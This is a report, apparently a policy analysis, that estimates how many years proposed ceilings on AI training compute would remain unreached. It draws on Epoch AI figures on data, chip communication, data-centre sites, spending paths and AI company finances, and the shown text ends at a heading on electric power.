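In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI examined four possible bottlenecks: electric power, chip production, training data and delays in communication between chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2 x 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Reaching that size would keep growth at about fourfold a year. The study expected power and chips to be the tightest limits.

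Data limits compute through a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, after a DeepMind model of 2022. A developer gets the best results from a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Since training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, the best-sized model for D tokens has D/20 parameters, and

training compute = 6 x (D / 20) x D = 0.3 x D^2

Ten times as much text therefore supports a hundred times as much compute. By this formula, training runs at the three ceilings based on Grok 4 would need about 130 trillion, 410 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens.

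Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. That is enough for a run of up to 8 x 10^28 FLOP, 1.6 times the middle ceiling. On the trend from Grok 4, developers would use up the web's text about four months after reaching that ceiling. The estimate ranges from 100 trillion tokens, if developers can use only existing collections, to 3,000 trillion, if private text counts too. At 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives only 3 x 10^27 FLOP, below even the lowest ceiling.

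Pictures and video would add to the supply. Epoch AI counted about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video on the internet, and assumed that each image or second carries as much information as 22 tokens of text. That makes about 400 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for growth, low-quality material and training on the same data several times, it estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^32 FLOP. That whole range is above the middle ceiling, but the highest ceiling, 5 x 10^29 FLOP, falls inside it.

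These estimates leave out synthetic data, which could remove the limit but would take more compute. Epoch AI's researchers reasoned that a model can write text good enough to train one ten times its size if it works through each answer at length, using about ten times the usual compute. Writing the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. If the ceiling counts the compute used for writing, the doubling would use up half a year of headroom at fourfold growth. The method works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining at the frontier, and models that learn mostly from other models' output can get worse.

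A data shortage also wouldn't physically prevent a larger run. A developer can train on the same text repeatedly or build a larger model than the data justifies, though each FLOP then brings less improvement. The forecast *model size scaling in 2023 2031* assumes that developers will keep increasing compute in this way. Its 2028 model has a quarter of the data that its compute calls for, and its 2031 model has a fifteenth. Reinforcement learning needs little new text, because the model produces its own attempts. A text shortage would therefore be more likely to slow the growth of pretraining than to end it, because each further increase would be less worthwhile.

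### Whether communication delays could stop growth first

Chips can share the work of a training run, but they can't do all of it at once. They process the data in batches, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back before the next can begin. At each layer the chips have to exchange results, which takes a minimum time however many of them there are. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

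(number of tokens / tokens per batch) x number of layers x delay per layer

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further adds little to what the model learns. Larger models need more data and more layers, so the minimum training time rises with the size of the run. Epoch AI assumed that a run would last at most nine months.

Epoch AI put the delay between chips inside one eight-chip server at about 14 microseconds per operation. Each layer needs four operations in each direction, which takes about 110 microseconds. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size people have guessed GPT-4 used, the largest possible run would be about 6 x 10^31 FLOP. Communication between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the largest run to 7 x 10^30 FLOP. Allowing for larger batches in larger models, Epoch AI settled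 on a range of 3 x 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is six times the highest ceiling, so communication delay would not stop growth before developers reached any of the three ceilings.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports a much lower limit. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that, with present technology, runs above 2 x 10^28 FLOP can't be done efficiently within three months because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. On the trend from Grok 4, developers would reach that size between October 2027 and March 2028, after the lowest ceiling but before the middle one.

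Developers could probably exceed that limit, because it applies to efficient runs and they could choose to leave expensive chips partly idle. A longer run would also raise the limit, because fewer chips could do the same work. Epoch AI's 2024 study identified larger groups of closely connected chips as one way to cut delays, and Nvidia has since moved from eight-chip servers to racks of 72. But if developers could not get around the limit, ceilings of 100 or 1,000 times Grok 4 would have no effect until better hardware arrived.

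## What data centres already built or under construction allow

Training compute can only keep growing if companies build the data centres for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years, and satellites can photograph every stage of the work. Outsiders can therefore already see most of the sites where developers could do the largest training runs before early 2028, and calculate how large those runs could be.

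### From chips to FLOP

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

**run size = H100-equivalents x FLOP/s per H100 x utilisation x seconds**

Epoch AI uses 1.979 x 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100, its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so the same chips perform about twice as many FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nvidia's data sheet gives 3.958 x 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves that figure because training runs generally don't use this trick. An analyst who picked the wrong speed could be off by a factor of four.

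According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier runs now appear to use 8-bit numbers. The calculations below assume that chips run at 25 per cent of their 8-bit peak speed, the middle of the range Epoch AI assumed for pretraining. That equals 50 per cent of 16-bit peak speed, so the results would also hold for a very efficient 16-bit run. A 16-bit run at 30 per cent of peak speed would be 40 per cent smaller.

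The formula's results are close to other estimates. For the largest site in September 2024, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents, it gives 4.3 x 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Grok 3, released five months later, took an estimated 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP, and the formula gives 1.6 x 10^27.

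### The largest single site

Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity at a single site. Colossus 1, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), held the record with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record then passed between Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, reaching 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. Colossus 2, in Memphis, raised it to 1.1 million in mid-2026. A line fitted to the ten records through May 2026 gives growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Varying the data to reflect errors in the estimates gave a range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

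In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the next records in its series to be 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 at Goodnight, a Texas site that Google probably owns; 3.5 million in November 2027 at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa; and 3.7 million in January 2028 at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. That left 15 months without a new record.

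The gap has since narrowed. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the record the 3.3-fold trend implies for that date (arithmetic). Epoch AI projected in August that the site would reach 1.8 million in February 2027, when its third building is due. Goodnight would then raise the record by only about 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects 4.1 million for the Louisiana site, still about a fifth below the trend for January 2028.

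These projections change a lot. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its figure for Cedar Rapids, which had risen to 3.7 million, to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The June series projected nearly a million for that site by mid-November, but on 23 October Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed none of its buildings as operational. In July, Epoch AI's *Goodnight* moved the opening of the Goodnight site's first building to December, six months later than in the June series. Amazon's New Carlisle site did not reach the capacity projected for June until October. But OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, passed a million on the projected day, and an older forecast of 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was about right.

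Epoch AI gets most of its figures by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs. Its researchers use the cooling capacity to estimate roughly how much power the machines inside can draw, then work out how many chips of the kind the owner has recently been buying would draw that much. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. For the record-holding sites, they expect their capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 about 80 per cent of the time. An error of that size would change the headroom by about two months if compute grows fourfold a year. They might also have missed a large site outside the United States.

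Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that would be 3 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's November estimate. ServerNews adds that when Musk announced a gigawatt of capacity at the site, satellite images showed cooling for only 350 megawatts. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, take SpaceXAI's larger plans seriously. They report that the company now aims for about 13 gigawatts across all its sites in 2027 and has 3.6 gigawatts under construction. If it reaches even half of that target, the planned records on Epoch AI's list will be too low.

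### Runs these sites could support

The table gives the formula's results for the record-holding sites, past and planned, assuming that each runs at 25 per cent of 8-bit peak speed and that a developer uses the whole site for one training run.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 4.3 x 10^26 | 1.2 x 10^27 |
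| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 4.8 x 10^27 | 1.3 x 10^28 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 6.3 x 10^27 | 1.7 x 10^28 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | 7.8 x 10^27 | 2.1 x 10^28 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | 2.0 million | 8.6 x 10^27 | 2.4 x 10^28 |
| November 2027 (planned in June, since cut) | Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 1.5 x 10^28 | 4.1 x 10^28 |
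| January 2028 (planned in June) | Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1.6 x 10^28 | 4.3 x 10^28 |
| January 2028 (latest plan) | Hyperion | 4.1 million | 1.8 x 10^28 | 4.9 x 10^28 |

A training run could already reach the lowest ceiling, 5 x 10^27 FLOP. A developer using all of Colossus 2 from mid-June 2026 could have reached it by the end of September, and four other sites could do so in four to five months.

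| Site | Users | H100-equivalents, November 2026 | Days to reach 5 x 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 79 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 115 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 143 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 152 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 152 |

With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, each run would take about twice as long. The real times would probably be longer still, because no developer is likely to devote a whole site to one run. Three companies share Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI also rents computing capacity to others, whereas Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of Abilene. Epoch AI also warns that the buildings of one data centre may not work as a single training cluster even when networked.

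Chinese developers are much further from this ceiling. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and would need two and a half years to perform 5 x 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic). A ceiling at ten times the known frontier would therefore constrain several American companies well before it constrained a Chinese company that relied on a single domestic site.

The middle ceiling, 5 x 10^28, is out of reach for any site now operating. Colossus 2 would need about two years at its present size, and even Musk's 3 million H100-equivalents would need almost 13 months. Hyperion would need 282 days at its latest planned size, so a run that started when the site opened in January 2028 would reach the ceiling that October. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach it at about the same time, in November 2028, and fivefold growth would reach it five months before the Hyperion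 run. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would reach the ceiling in late June, still later than the fivefold date. If Hyperion opened six months late, the run would not reach the ceiling until spring 2029.

Linking sites could bring the date forward. Epoch AI guesses that Meta will also own the chips at Cedar Rapids, and the two sites together could reach the middle ceiling in about six months. Training across several campuses is still uncommon, and developers have demonstrated it only on runs well below the frontier.

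No announced site is nearly large enough for a run at the highest ceiling. A nine-month run of 5 x 10^29 FLOP would take about 43 million H100-equivalents, more than twice all the AI computing capacity chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If the single-site record kept growing 3.3-fold a year from its November 2026 level, some site would reach that size in autumn 2029, and the run would finish in mid-2030. That date is again close to the one the fourfold trend gives, but it depends on a growth rate that Epoch AI measured over less than two years.

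### Why runs are unlikely to last much longer than nine months

A developer could get more FLOP from the same site by training for longer. However, developers settle most of a model's design before training starts, so a long run can miss later improvements. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these gains make each dollar of training about four times as effective every year. A developer that starts later has less time to train but better methods and hardware.

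Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date and starts training T years before then. The amount of computation is proportional to T, but each year of lead time costs a factor of 4.05 in effectiveness, so the value of the run is proportional to

T / 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. If they improved twofold a year, the same formula would give 12 months, and if they improved sixfold a year, it would give less than six months.

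The limit is soft. By this formula, a year-long run would be worth only about 6 per cent less than one of the best length, and it would use 40 per cent more FLOP. A developer willing to accept that loss could take Hyperion past the middle ceiling without extra chips. Developers can also add newly bought chips partway through a run, as Epoch AI notes, so they aren't limited to their original hardware during a long run.

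Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The later dates look more likely if GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days, as reported in the press. Runs of that length could still grow two- to threefold before reaching the limit, which would take until 2029 at 1.4-fold a year.

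Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, so growth slows once run length reaches its limit. Removing that third, on a logarithmic scale, reduces fourfold annual growth to 2.5-fold and fivefold to 2.9-fold. Dividing instead by 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for annual growth in run length, gives 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The table shows the headroom at each of these slower rates, counted from when run length stops growing.

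| Ceiling, as a multiple of the frontier at that time | Years at 2.5x a year | Years at 2.9x a year | Years at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

If compute grew fourfold a year until May 2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, a ceiling set in December 2026 at 100 times the frontier would last 4.8 years, compared with 3.3 years if fourfold growth continued. Epoch AI points out that developers could make up for the lost growth by building clusters faster or spreading training runs over several clusters.

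### Clusters have grown more slowly than training runs

The long-run record suggests that building faster would be a change from the past trend. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI computing clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted a trend to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The speed of these leading clusters in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Company-owned clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, and government and university clusters grew 1.9-fold.

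That is well below the four to five times a year at which training runs grew. This is mostly because runs got longer and developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit arithmetic, a change that a measure of 16-bit speed does not capture. Measured at the fastest speed their chips offer, company clusters grew 3.0-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.2, the same as the growth Epoch AI measured for frontier models since 2018. Each move to shorter numbers gives only a one-off gain, and the remaining gains are smaller because most frontier runs apparently use 8-bit arithmetic already.

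Pilz and colleagues also calculated how fast a cluster each of the largest training runs needed, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. Throughout the period, the leading company clusters were about ten times faster. The calculation leaves out the experiments that developers do before a final run, which also need chips. Even so, it means that for years a developer could have done a run several times the size of the record without building a new cluster. The headroom under the lowest ceiling, in particular, depends on developers continuing to use that capacity for other work.

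Their data covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI clusters, and one missing large cluster could shift the trend. Epoch AI's newer estimate for single sites is 3.3-fold growth a year, but its range of 2.3 to 5.1 includes the older 2.5-fold rate, so it does not clearly show that construction has sped up since 2024. Colossus 2 is about 50 per cent larger than it would be if the record had grown 2.5-fold a year from Colossus 1's size in March 2025. If the record grew 2.5-fold a year from Colossus 2's present size, a site big enough for the highest ceiling would open in the summer of 2030, and a nine-month run there would reach 5 x 10^29 FLOP in spring 2031.

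## If spending on the largest clusters levels off

Companies spend more on the largest clusters every year, and that increase has produced most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the largest run by multiplying the cost of the cluster, the computing speed that each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Cost grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar about 1.3-fold and run length about 1.13-fold. Together they give 4.4-fold growth a year, close to the 4.6-fold that Epoch AI takes as the historical trend. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would increase training compute only about 1.47-fold a year (1.3 × 1.13).

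The threefold figure is less solid than the other two. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in speed per dollar and in run length, so any error in the last two carries over into the spending figure. It did not fit the figure to a record of cluster costs. For speed per dollar, it started from an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including a share of the server and network, and assumed that chips get about 1.4 times faster each year while their prices rise by a factor of up to 1.2. For run length, it started from 100 days and assumed a middle case between no growth and growth of 31 per cent a year up to nine months.

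### Three paths to 2030

Epoch AI projected three paths for the cost of the largest cluster, each starting from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. The median path continues past trends until 2030. On the conservative path, companies finish the clusters they were already building, AI progress disappoints them, and spending levels off. On the aggressive path, investors expect trillions of dollars in AI revenue within a decade, and developers avoid the red tape that slows construction.

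| Path | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | First run above 10^28 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Largest run in 2030 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 2029 at the earliest | 61 | 2 to 4 x 10^28 FLOP |
| Median | $200 billion | 2028 | 235 | 1.3 to 2.4 x 10^29 FLOP |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 2027 | 528 | 0.7 to 1.2 x 10^30 FLOP |

The last column converts dollars into FLOP using Epoch AI's assumptions: a price of $36,000 per H100 in mid-2023, speed per dollar that grows 1.3-fold each year after that, chips running at 25 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, and a training run of 100 to 184 days. By 2030 the conservative path falls just short of the middle ceiling of 5 x 10^28 FLOP. The median path passes it but stays below the highest ceiling, 5 x 10^29 FLOP, which only the aggressive path exceeds.

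The median path is slower than its description suggests. Threefold annual growth from $3 billion would reach about $730 billion at the start of 2030, but Epoch AI's figure is $200 billion. That implies average growth of 2.3-fold a year, and therefore about 3.4-fold annual growth in training compute (arithmetic). Epoch AI's researchers first used $300 billion, then lowered it after checking how much electric power all the training runs together would need.

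On the conservative path, Epoch AI expects three new models in 2030 to use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 11 on the median path and 56 on the aggressive one. Low investment would therefore give inspectors fewer companies to watch, as well as more time.

Epoch AI tested its method on past years and found that forecasts made two years ahead missed the yearly number of large models by about five on average. The test extrapolated total training compute directly instead of calculating it from spending, so it provides no evidence about which of the three spending paths is most likely.

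### What the largest cluster costs now

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, Colossus 2, which had a little under a gigawatt in September 2026, would cost about $35 billion. This is more than the conservative path's figure for 2030, but it covers the whole data centre, while the scenarios count only the computing hardware (chips, servers, switches and cables).

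Two methods give similar estimates for the cost of the hardware alone. Servers account for 60 per cent of the lifetime cost of such a site, and 60 per cent of $35 billion is $21 billion. Pricing the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 with the assumptions behind the table gives $22 billion. Threefold growth from $3 billion would have reached about $24 billion by late 2026, so spending on the largest site has kept to the trend. On the same assumptions, the hardware for Meta's Hyperion would cost about $45 billion in January 2028. For the conservative path to hold, Meta would have to leave much of that site unbuilt or never use most of it for a single run.

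Developers' spending on a single training run may already have begun to level off. At $3 million to $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, the roughly 100,000 GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, would cost $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster behind Grok 3 cost $4 billion. If those figures are about right, the cost of the hardware behind the largest run hardly rose between early 2025 and 2026, while the hardware at the largest site became about five times as expensive.

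### If spending stops rising now

At a constant budget, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. A ceiling at ten times the real frontier would then last 5.7 years, until August 2032, and ceilings at 100 and 1,000 times would last until spring 2038 and late 2043.

Even those dates assume that runs keep getting longer. If runs started at 100 days and lengthened 1.13-fold a year, they would reach the best length of 8.6 months after about eight years. After that, training compute would grow only because computation got cheaper, at 1.3-fold a year. The middle ceiling would then last about 14 years in total and the highest about 23 (arithmetic).

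However, a developer that has been using only part of its hardware can do a bigger run without a bigger budget. Colossus 2 is already big enough to reach a ceiling at ten times Grok 4's training compute, even if spending levels off. Higher ceilings would take longer to reach. A new cluster costing the same as Colossus 2 could not perform 5 x 10^28 FLOP in nine months until about 2031, or 5 x 10^29 until about 2040 (calculated assuming speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year).

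The effect of flat spending also depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest cluster would level off. If a company's yearly budget levels off instead, its stock of chips keeps growing for several years, because it buys new chips faster than old ones wear out. A developer that could link its old and new chips would have a steadily larger cluster over those years on a flat budget.

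### If spending stops rising after 2028

A sudden halt is an extreme case. Suppose instead that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year for two more years, to the end of 2028, and 1.5-fold a year after that. In the first two years the frontier grows 4.5^2, or about 20-fold. A developer therefore reaches the lowest ceiling during the fast period, after 1.5 years. A ceiling of 100 times the frontier is still a factor of 100 / 20.25 = 4.94 away when growth slows, and covering that factor takes

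ln(4.94) / ln(1.5) = 3.9 years

which makes 5.9 years in all. For a ceiling at 1,000 times the frontier, the remaining factor is 49.4 and the total is 11.6 years. The table repeats the calculation for other dates at which spending could stop rising.

| Spending stops rising | 10 times the frontier | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (December 2026) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
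| End of 2027 | 3.0 years | 8.6 years | 14.3 years |
| End of 2028 | 1.5 years | 5.9 years | 11.6 years |
| End of 2029 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 8.9 years |
| Never | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

The higher the ceiling, the more its headroom depends on spending. If spending levels off at the end of 2028, the lowest ceiling gains no headroom, the middle one gains nearly three years and the highest gains seven. Until training compute reaches a ceiling, each further year of fast growth shortens the headroom by 2.7 years, because one year of 4.5-fold growth raises compute as much as 3.7 years of 1.5-fold annual growth.

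Knowing the size of the largest training run also matters much more when growth is slow. If that run is twice as large as negotiators believe, a ceiling fixed in FLOP loses half a year of headroom at fourfold annual growth but 1.7 years at 1.5-fold growth. If spending levels off at the end of 2028, a ceiling of 5 x 10^28 FLOP, 100 times Grok 4, lasts 5.9 years if Grok 4 is still the largest run but only 3.4 years if Astra took 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP.

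Spending could also keep growing, but more slowly. In Epoch AI's median path, the cost of the largest cluster rises by 20 per cent a year after 2030. If that slower growth began at the end of 2028, training compute would grow 1.76-fold a year from then, and the middle and highest ceilings would last 4.8 and 8.9 years (arithmetic). Those are more than one year and nearly three years shorter, respectively, than if spending stayed flat.

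### The case for a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, argues that spending on the largest clusters will stop rising before the end of the decade. It calculates that speed rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, between the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for Abilene in 2026. The cost of the largest cluster was rising 2.35-fold a year, to between $22 billion and $28 billion at Abilene. At that pace a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it argues nobody would pay unless AI had become transformative by then. Once spending levels off, speed would grow only as fast as speed per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Speed would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold at the slower rate would take 22 years.

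The $140 billion cluster would be enough for a training run of about 5 x 10^28 FLOP, which is the middle ceiling. On this argument, developers would reach that ceiling just as spending leveled off, and the tenfold increase from there to the highest ceiling would take another 6.8 years (arithmetic).

Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that growth would slow but disagreed about how much. One expected that, even with flat investment, chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold a year. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth, which shortens that last step to 5.2 years. Another pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins might largely disappear, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. The reply was that this saving would come only once and would cut the 22 years by at most 2.8.

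The largest cloud companies' accounts give the argument some support. Epoch AI fitted trends to figures from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70 per cent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing any of it, grew about 23 per cent. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though starting the fit at a different date could move that by about a quarter either way.

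From January to September 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion, the first shortfall since 2011, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which cites a Reuters analysis. They cut share buybacks by 83 per cent over the same period. If the trends in spending and cash intake continued to 2028, the companies would need roughly $1 trillion that year from savings, borrowing or new shares (this report's calculation). *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six big spenders, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

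A shortfall does not force the companies to stop. All five are still profitable, because they pay for data centres up front but charge the cost against profits over many years. But they now depend on lenders and shareholders to fund further growth, and shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12 per cent on 29 October, their worst day ever, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Amazon's fell by as much as 7 per cent that evening, after it reported that it had spent $42.4 billion more than it generated over the past year.

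Financial analysts already expect spending to level off. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has the big cloud companies' capital spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If that happens, the computing capacity they buy each year would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Forecasts this far ahead deserve some scepticism, since the companies have raised even their own plans within a single year. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four largest planned at the start of 2026 to spend at least $640 billion that year and now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion.

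AI developers also cannot outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, by computing power, at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's. For the world's to quadruple each year, capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 per cent of the present world economy (arithmetic). Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

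### The case for continued growth

The essay's prediction depends on AI not having paid for itself by about 2029, and AI revenue has grown much faster since the essay appeared. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025. These totals are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

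You and Bye do not know whether this growth will last. AI agents that write software may have set off a single burst of demand, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and growth could soon slow, or each new ability may open another market. If combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years, so growth must either slow before then or transform the economy.

Developers' spending on computing has risen almost as fast. It grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If those rates continue and speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, Anthropic could buy 5.2 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and OpenAI 3.9 times as much. Budgets growing that fast could sustain the old rate of growth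 in training compute if developers kept spending the same share on their largest run.

Cloud companies also plan to spend more. Amazon's chief executive told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. SpaceX plans to spend even more relative to its size, raising its capital spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027 to expand the Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The 2027 figure is about twice what *Slowdown After 2028* considered borderline for a cluster in 2028, though SpaceX may not manage to spend it all and some would go on buildings and power.

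Developers don't have to pay for all of this themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt from outside investors for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Most of it, $34.5 billion, goes to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. The partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take up to about $700 billion at the price of the first deal (this report's calculation).

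This arrangement shifts risk to the suppliers but doesn't remove it, because paying them still depends on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from about 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. Revenue could keep growing exponentially and easily cover the commitments, or demand for Anthropic's products could be near saturation.

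Anthropic's existing contracts suggest that its computing spending will grow more slowly than it has in the past. Its five largest computing deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is 2.6 times its spending rate in the third quarter, which it would reach in only about eight months if spending kept growing fourfold a year (this report's calculation). Anthropic can still sign more deals. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the contracts it signs by mid-2027 will largely determine its computing budget for 2028.

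Spending growth is therefore unlikely to stop immediately. Much of the spending for 2027 is already under contract or under construction, and companies would abandon it only if revenue collapsed. Unbroken growth into the 2030s is also unlikely, because only a much faster-growing economy could supply the money needed each year. Spending on the largest clusters will more probably slow between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. If it stopped rising completely in that period, a ceiling at ten times the real frontier would last 1.5 to 3 years, one at 100 times would last 3 to 9 years, and one at 1,000 times would last 9 to 14 years. If it slowed gradually, each ceiling would last closer to the lower end of its range.

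## If electric power sets the pace

A developer that can afford a larger cluster still needs the electricity to run it. In a 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. The headroom a power shortage would add depends on how much power a run at each ceiling needs, how quickly one site can get it, and whether developers can split a run between sites.

### How much power a run needs

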